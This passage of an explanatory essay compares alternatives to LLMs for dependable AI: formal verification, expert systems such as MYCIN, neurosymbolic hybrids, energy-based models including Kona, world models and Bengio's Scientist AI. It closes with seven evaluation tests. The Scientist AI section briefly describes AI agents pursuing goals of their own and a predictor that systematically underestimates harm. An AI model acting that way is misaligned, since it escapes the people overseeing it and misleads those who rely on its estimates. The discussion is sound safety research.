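Andrew Dickson made the main case against such plans in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024). Dickson argues that proofs are about symbols and apply to the world only through a model of it, and that no adequate model exists for the dangers people worry about most. Proving that a new molecule is harmless, for example, would require a precise model of how it acts in a human body, which biology is nowhere near providing. Even with such a model, the proof would need accurate data about the starting conditions, such as the state of a particular patient. A proof about a machine's design also can't show that a particular machine was built to that design, or that nobody has tampered with it since.

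Medicine and law also have standards that can't be specified exactly without changing them, and better science would not remove this difficulty. For example, a doctor has to take "reasonable care", and courts decide what that means partly by looking at cases nobody had foreseen.

Nora Ammann, who has worked on the ARIA programme, defended the proposal in *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* (2025). She argues that it doesn't need a complete model of the world, only one that is good enough for a particular use and errs on the side of caution. Engineers already certify bridges and aircraft with simplified models that overstate the loads. A guarantee based on stated assumptions is also easier to examine than a neural network with no stated assumptions, because critics can challenge the assumptions one by one.

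The reply works where the physics is well understood and a cautious model still leaves the system room to act. That was true of the balancing pendulum in the Simplex experiments but not of the rover. Dickson's objection is much stronger for tasks that consist of understanding what somebody wrote. To verify an LLM that sorts referral letters, a hospital would need an exact definition of "urgent" that covers any letter a doctor might send. If a checker could apply that definition, the hospital could use it to sort the letters and wouldn't need the LLM.

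## Other architectures, and what they would have to show

A proof checker screens an LLM's output, but some researchers and companies would replace the LLM itself. Their proposals range from the written rules of the 1970s to neural networks that never produce text, and only some are deterministic.

### Written rules

An expert system consists of if-then rules that specialists have put into words and a program, called an inference engine, that applies them. MYCIN, built at Stanford University in the 1970s, used several hundred such rules to choose antibiotics. It started from a question, such as which bacterium was causing an infection, looked for rules that could answer it, and asked the doctor for the facts those rules needed.

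MYCIN was deterministic, yet it could express doubt. Each rule had a certainty, and if two rules supported the same conclusion with certainties a and b, the engine combined them as

a + b × (1 − a)

MYCIN therefore combined certainties of 0.6 and 0.5 into 0.8. In a blind comparison on meningitis cases, outside specialists accepted 65% of MYCIN's treatment plans and between 42.5% and 62.5% of those from Stanford's infectious disease specialists.

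MYCIN could fail on cases its rules didn't cover. In 1984 the computer scientist John McCarthy wrote that, for a patient with cholera bacteria in the intestine, it would recommend two weeks of tetracycline and nothing else. The drug would kill the bacteria, but the patient would probably die long before then. MYCIN had no rule about this danger and no way to detect that one was missing. Engineers call such systems brittle because they work well within their limits but fail without warning outside them.

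Commercial systems also needed updating as the world changed. From 1980, Digital Equipment Corporation used an expert system called XCON to choose the parts for each computer a customer ordered. By 1986 it had handled about 80,000 orders with an accuracy of 95% to 98%, so a deterministic system of written rules still got at least one order in 50 wrong. Every new product required new rules, and with thousands already in place, it was hard to foresee how a new rule would interact with the rest. Specialists often can't explain how they reach a judgement, so there are no rules to write down.

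The idea still has supporters. UKTN's *LLMs are impressive but unreliable, we need AI built on expert knowledge* warns that LLMs can "behave strangely and fail catastrophically". MYCIN's cholera treatment also fits that description. The advantage of written rules is that, after such a failure, an engineer can find the gap and add the missing rule.

In the recent paper *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching*, Case and Danger describe a purely symbolic system, with no neural network, that they tested on ARC-AGI-2, a set of unfamiliar puzzles in which the solver has to work out a hidden rule from a few examples. The system searches for short programs that reproduce the examples. It solved 13.33% of the public puzzles at a cost of $0.000035 each. That score is impressive for the price but far too low to rely on. The search is evolutionary, which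 normally means making random changes and keeping the good ones, so even purely symbolic AI need not be deterministic.

### Rules combined with neural networks

The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus has argued since the 1990s that neural networks need symbols. In one of his early experiments, he trained a small network to copy binary numbers, using only even ones, which end in 0. When given an odd number, the network failed to copy the final 1. A person who sees the same examples infers that the output equals the input for any number, but the network had learned to copy only the digits that appeared in each position during training.

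Marcus concludes that AI should be neurosymbolic, with neural networks to recognise patterns and symbolic programs to apply rules. Much of the industry now builds such hybrids, including LLMs that call a calculator or send their proofs to Lean. Case and Danger combined their own system with a neural one and reached 31.53% on the contest leaderboard, which they say is higher than either part scored alone. They say they don't want a return to pure symbolic AI.

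A hybrid's behavior depends on how it divides the work between its symbolic and neural parts. The symbolic part can be deterministic and open to inspection, while the neural part may sample its output or decode greedily. The neural part usually runs first, to turn a customer's message into symbols, and the rules that follow can't correct a misreading like the $84 refund. Marcus's case is therefore strong for the reasoning done on those symbols but much weaker for interpreting the message.

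### Choosing the answer with the lowest energy

An energy-based model gives each possible answer a number, called its energy, that says how badly the answer fits the input. It then picks the answer that fits best:

y* = argmin E(x, y)

Here x is the input, y is a possible answer, E(x, y) is its energy, and "argmin" means the y with the lowest energy. The formula contains no random draw, which is why it appeals to people who want determinism.

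It also leaves out where E comes from. LeCun, Chopra and colleagues (2006), in *A Tutorial on Energy-Based Learning*, describe the usual procedure. Engineers choose a family of functions with adjustable numbers W, then set W so that the correct answers in a collection of examples get lower energies than the wrong ones. The formula is really

y* = argmin E_W(x, y)

and W depends on the training data, just as an LLM's weights do. Suppose a trained model reads the message about the two lamps and gives a refund of $42 an energy of 1.3 and a refund of $84 an energy of 0.9. It will choose $84 every time. The choice is perfectly repeatable, and it is wrong.

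Engineers can write the energy function themselves instead of having a model learn it. A formula in logic converts exactly into an energy function that is lowest wherever the formula is true. But the result is a rule-based system in another notation, so somebody still has to know the rules.

### Energy and probability

The difference between energies and probabilities is smaller than the marketing suggests. A standard formula turns one into the other:

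P(y | x) = e^(−βE(x, y)) / (sum of e^(−βE(x, y′)) over all possible answers y′)

If β is 1/T and each energy is a token's score with the sign reversed, this is the softmax formula that LLMs use. The scores of 2 for "Canberra" and 1 for "Sydney" become energies of −2 and −1. Picking the token with the lowest energy gives "Canberra", as greedy decoding does.

The same works for whole texts. Dai and Du (2026), in *An Energy-Based Perspective on Machine Learning*, note that an autoregressive model defines an energy too. It is the sum of the negative logarithms of the token probabilities:

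E(x, y) = −ln p_1 − ln p_2 − … − ln p_n

So an LLM already is an energy-based model in the mathematical sense. The practical difference is in the search. Suppose an answer can begin with word A (60%) or word B (40%). The best continuation has a probability of 50% after A and 90% after B. Greedy decoding takes A and produces a text with a probability of 0.30 and an energy of 1.20. Starting with B gives a text with a probability of 0.36 and an energy of 1.02. A method that compares complete answers finds this better text, which is a valid argument for energy-based designs on problems where every part has to fit every other part.

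A drawback of energies is that they aren't a reliable basis for deciding when a model should abstain. In the refund example, with β = 1, the two energies correspond to probabilities of 60% for $84 and 40% for $42. If training had produced energies ten times as large, 9 and 13, the model would still choose $84, but the same formula would give it a probability of 98%. LeCun and colleagues warn that energies come in arbitrary units. They write that turning energies into probabilities is the only consistent way to calibrate them when a person or another system has to use the output. They advise against this extra work for a robot that only has to steer left or right.

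### A search that starts at random

With three possible refunds, a program can compute every energy and compare them. With a page of text or a plan for a power grid it can't, so it has to search. A common method is gradient descent, which moves a trial answer downhill in small steps:

z_(t+1) = z_t − α × (slope of E at z_t)

where z_t is the trial answer after t steps and α is the step size. The search stops in a valley, which may not be the deepest one. Take the energy

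E(y) = (y² − 1)² + 0.2y

The function has its lowest point near y = −1 and a second, shallower valley near y = 1, with a ridge between them near y = 0.05. A search that always starts at y = 0.5 and moves downhill is deterministic, but it always ends in the shallower valley, which is the wrong answer. A search that starts at a random point sometimes finds the right one.

Chen, Gladstone and colleagues (2026), in *Energy-Based Reasoners*, describe a small model that starts from random numbers, adds more random noise at every step of the descent, and stops when the slope is nearly flat. They trained it on 1,000 hard Sudoku puzzles, which they expanded to about a million using transformations that keep a puzzle valid, and tested it on 422,786 others. With one run per puzzle, it solved 99.4%, leaving roughly 2,500 unsolved. When it ran five times per puzzle and kept the answer with the lowest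 energy, it solved 99.9%.

Much of the accuracy depends on the descent. When the team replaced it with a directly learned update and kept the rest, accuracy fell from 98.96% to 60.05%. The randomness also helps find different solutions. On a chess puzzle with several solutions, 20 runs found 92% of the different solutions that 20 runs could have found, while a single fixed run can find only one.

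The results were weaker on mazes. The model solved 87.4% of 1,000 test mazes in one run and 88.3% when the lowest-energy answer was taken from five runs. If the runs had failed independently and the lowest energy had always identified a right answer, five runs would have solved practically every maze. So either the runs shared their errors or the learned energy was sometimes lower for wrong paths than for right ones. Chen and colleagues suspect that 1,000 training mazes were too few.

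In the tests, runs that ended in a correct answer usually settled at a low energy, while failed runs tended to keep moving. A system in high-stakes use could therefore abstain whenever the search doesn't settle. This wouldn't catch every error, because some runs settle on a wrong answer. The tests also covered only structured puzzles.

Whether energy-based models work at large scale is also an open question. *Energy-Based Transformers are Scalable Learners and Thinkers* (2025) reported that no foundation model (a large general-purpose model like the ones behind chatbots) of this type was publicly known. In the version published a year later, Gladstone (2026) reports that extra computation helped energy-based models most on data unlike their training data. This trend is encouraging for reliability, but it was found in research models and doesn't provide an error rate.

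### Kona and the claim of certainty

Logical Intelligence sells the best-known commercial version. Its slogan on the *Kona 1.0* page is "Certainty, Not Probability", and the company writes there that its model enforces constraints rather than predicting likely outcomes. By July 2026 it was advertising under the title *Building Deterministic AI*. In September its chief strategy officer, Patrick Hillmann, promoted the model on a podcast, and TWiT's *Why Energy-Based AI Models Could Change How Businesses Use Artificial Intelligence* (2026) summarises the promise as "deterministic and repeatable results".

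Logical Intelligence's own technical account, *Energy-Based Models for Reasoning, LLMs for the Interface* (2026), is more modest and describes Kona as learning its energy function and improving a draft solution with "approximate gradient information". As TWiT describes it, a client who wants new molecules supplies data on stable and unstable ones. Kona learns from these data what makes a molecule stable, so it can learn the wrong thing. Whether Kona gives the same answer to the same problem each time depends on how the search starts and whether it adds noise, and the company's account covers neither.

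The public evidence is a Sudoku contest. Logical Intelligence's *What Sudoku Reveals About AI Reasoning Architectures* (2026) reports that Kona solved 96.2% of the puzzles over about a week of public use, taking 313 milliseconds on average. A group of leading LLMs solved 2%, and the best of them, GPT-5.2, solved 6.9%. Running Kona cost about $4 in computing time, and running the LLMs cost about $11,000.

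These figures show that Kona suits such puzzles far better than an LLM that has to reason in words. They also contradict the slogan, because Kona failed on about one puzzle in 26, or some 500 in total, in a game with simple rules. The company had switched off the LLMs' ability to run code, since they would otherwise have written a conventional solver. That was fair for comparing reasoning rather than programming, but a buyer would also want to know how Kona compares with such a solver. A conventional solver, which tries digits and backtracks, is deterministic and solves every valid Sudoku, and any of those LLMs could have written one.

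A short program can also check a finished grid. Such a check would catch any wrong solution from Kona or an LLM, so Kona's advantage would be in how many puzzles it completes and at what price. Programs can check factory schedules and chip layouts too, so Kona may well prove valuable there. When Logical Intelligence named LeCun to its leadership, it also announced trials with partners in energy, advanced manufacturing and semiconductors. Results from those trials would be much better evidence than Sudoku.

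Even the company wants to use LLMs to translate between people and Kona. Its other product, Aleph, coordinates calls to Kona, LLMs and other tools. The company's best result for verified answers is Aleph's near-perfect score on a set of formal mathematics problems, where an answer counts only if a proof checker accepts it.

### Models that predict the world

LeCun's own programme is broader. He thinks that errors compound when a model writes token by token, and that a machine should instead learn how the world behaves and plan with that knowledge. *Introduction to Latent Variable Energy-Based Models* (2023) summarises the design, whose main building block is the hierarchical joint embedding predictive architecture (H-JEPA).

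One network turns an observation, such as a video frame, into a short list of numbers that keeps the important features. A second network predicts the list for a later moment. The energy is the distance between the predicted list and the one computed from the actual later observation. If a cup slides off a table, the model has to predict that it will break, but not where every piece will land. An extra variable represents what the first observation doesn't determine, such as which way a car will turn at a junction.

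To plan, the machine imagines the results of different actions. If s_t is its summary of the world at step t and C is the cost of being in that state, it looks for the actions a_1 to a_H that minimise

C(s_1) + C(s_2) + … + C(s_H), where s_t = g(s_(t−1), a_t)

and g is the learned prediction. This is argmin again, with the same two sources of error, a wrong model and an incomplete search. LeCun's objection to LLMs applies here too, because each prediction becomes the input to the next and a mistake in s_1 carries over into s_2. The hierarchy is meant to soften this by making long-range predictions in a few coarse steps.

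In 2025 Meta, where LeCun was then chief AI scientist, tested a model of this family on robot arms. It had learned mainly from more than a million hours of video. The arms picked up unfamiliar objects and put them somewhere else in 65% to 80% of attempts. The planner tried many random sequences of actions and narrowed them down to the best, so it wasn't deterministic either. This was a good result for a robot in a place it had never seen, but the model is no closer to meeting a safety standard than the agents in the Princeton study. A design for acting in the physical world is also less useful to a hospital that needs to sort letters.

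### Better probabilities instead of determinism

Yoshua Bengio, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with LeCun and Geoffrey Hinton, goes in nearly the opposite direction from Kona's slogan. His "Scientist AI" would output nothing but probabilities. He founded the non-profit LawZero in June 2025 to build it, with $40 million from philanthropists, according to Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?*

The main worry behind Scientist AI is that AI agents will pursue goals of their own. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), the original proposal, recommends a system that explains the world without acting in it. In a simple example from LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI*, the input is the statement "It will rain in Montreal on 1 January 2030" and the output is a probability, 0.05.

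An LLM estimates which text is likely to come next, so it can give a common falsehood a high probability. LawZero wants to separate what people write from what is true by labelling the training data. It would label measurements and proven theorems as facts, and nearly everything else as a claim someone made, with the source and date. The system would then have to estimate whether each claim is true.

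Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, describe two ways to compute an answer. The network can give a probability directly, or a second component can propose explanations, over which the system averages. By the law of total probability, both should agree:

P(X) = sum of P(z) × P(X | z) over all explanations z

Suppose a system gives a parcel a 0.7 probability of going by air and 0.3 by road, and a probability of arriving by Friday of 0.9 if it goes by air and 0.4 if it goes by road. The overall probability of arriving by Friday is then 0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.4 = 0.75. If the system gives 0.6 when asked for that probability directly, it contradicts itself, and its answer depends on how the user splits up the question. *Latent Coherence* (2026) turns this into a test for existing LLMs, whose training doesn't enforce consistency between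 such answers.

The averaging isn't deterministic, since the system draws a small sample of explanations. If it drew 16 in the parcel example, in proportion to their probabilities, the result would typically land between 0.69 and 0.81. Fixing the seed would make the result repeatable, but getting closer to 0.75 would take a larger sample.

Before the system releases an answer, it estimates how likely harm is if it does so (p_1) and if it stays silent (p_0). It returns "no prediction" if

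ln(p_1/(1 − p_1)) − ln(p_0/(1 − p_0)) > α

for a chosen limit α. LawZero's example is a question about whether certain steps would produce a deadly toxin. If answering carries a 30% risk of harm, and silence carries, say, 1%, the left side is about 3.7, and a cautious limit would block the answer.

Bengio and colleagues prove that, under their assumptions, training is unlikely to produce a dangerous predictor. Such a predictor would have to underestimate harm in a coordinated way across many questions. Few of the possible predictors do this, and training never rewards it, because the training signal doesn't depend on what happens after an answer is released.

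The theorem doesn't bound honest mistakes caused by too little data or computing power. Danger is also measured against the conclusions a perfect reasoner would draw from the training data, and those conclusions may be wrong. The team specifies what the data labelling must achieve but doesn't supply a finished method for it. Wiblin, introducing an interview with Bengio, mentions critics who expect the approach to be less solid in practice and fear that it will come too late to matter.

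If it worked, though, it would provide the required bound on errors without determinism. A hospital could act only on statements with at least a 99.9% probability of being true and pass the rest to a doctor. With good calibration, at most about one in 1,000 of the accepted statements would be false. To check this, the hospital would need a sample of about 3,000 accepted statements without an error, by the rule of three.

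### Seven tests

Anyone who offers a replacement for LLMs should have to show results for the whole task, from the customer's message to the final action. These tests cover what that requires:

1. **Open-ended input.** The system has to cope with requests as people write them. If an LLM translates them first, its misreadings count as the system's errors.
2. **A bounded error rate in a stated domain.** The developer says which inputs the system is for, and testers draw a random sample of them large enough for the target.
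3. **Recognition of cases outside that domain.** Testers mix in unfamiliar cases and count how many the system flags, and how many ordinary cases it flags by mistake. MYCIN would have failed on cholera.
4. **Stable answers to equivalent inputs.** For text, this means rewording. For Sudoku, testers can rotate the grid or swap all the 3s and 7s, which leaves the puzzle equally hard for a conventional solver.
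5. **Traceable causes of failure.** After an error, an engineer can find what caused it, correct it and show that the correction holds for similar cases.
6. **Acceptable cost.** This includes writing and updating rules or collecting training data, as well as running the system.
7. **A better result than an LLM with checks.** The LLM in the comparison may use code, lookups, scripts and proof checkers, with the same budget.

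In the table, "no evidence" means that the developers' papers and announcements give no result for the test.

| Test | Written rules | Neurosymbolic hybrids | Energy-based models | World models | Scientist AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open-ended input | Fail | Pass, through the neural part | No evidence; Kona uses an LLM for this | No evidence for written requests | Intended; no evidence |
| Bounded error rate | Possible where exact rules exist | Shown for machine-checked proofs | Measured on puzzles only | No evidence | No evidence; the theorem leaves out honest mistakes |
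| Recognition of outside cases | Only if someone wrote a rule for it | Partial; a misreading can hide the problem | Promising signal on puzzles | No evidence | Intended; no evidence |
| Equivalent inputs | Pass, if they become the same symbols | Depends on the neural part | No evidence | No evidence | Intended; no evidence |
| Traceable causes | Pass | Pass for the rules only | Kona's maker claims it can locate broken constraints | No evidence | Explanations intended; no evidence |
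| Cost | Cheap to run, expensive to maintain | Varies | Low on puzzles | No evidence for comparable work | No evidence |
| Better than an LLM with checks | On narrow, stable tasks | Many are LLMs with checks | No evidence | No evidence | No evidence |

The last row has the most serious gap, which a fairly cheap test could fill for at least one kind of work. A manufacturer could have Kona solve a few thousand past scheduling problems, and have an LLM write a program for a conventional solver to do the same. A checker that knows the factory's rules would reject invalid schedules from both. The manufacturer could then compare how many valid schedules each produced, how good they were and what they cost. It should run the comparison once with requests that engineers have already put into exact form and once with the original emails, because a system that wins easily on the exact requests could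 lose its lead on the emails.
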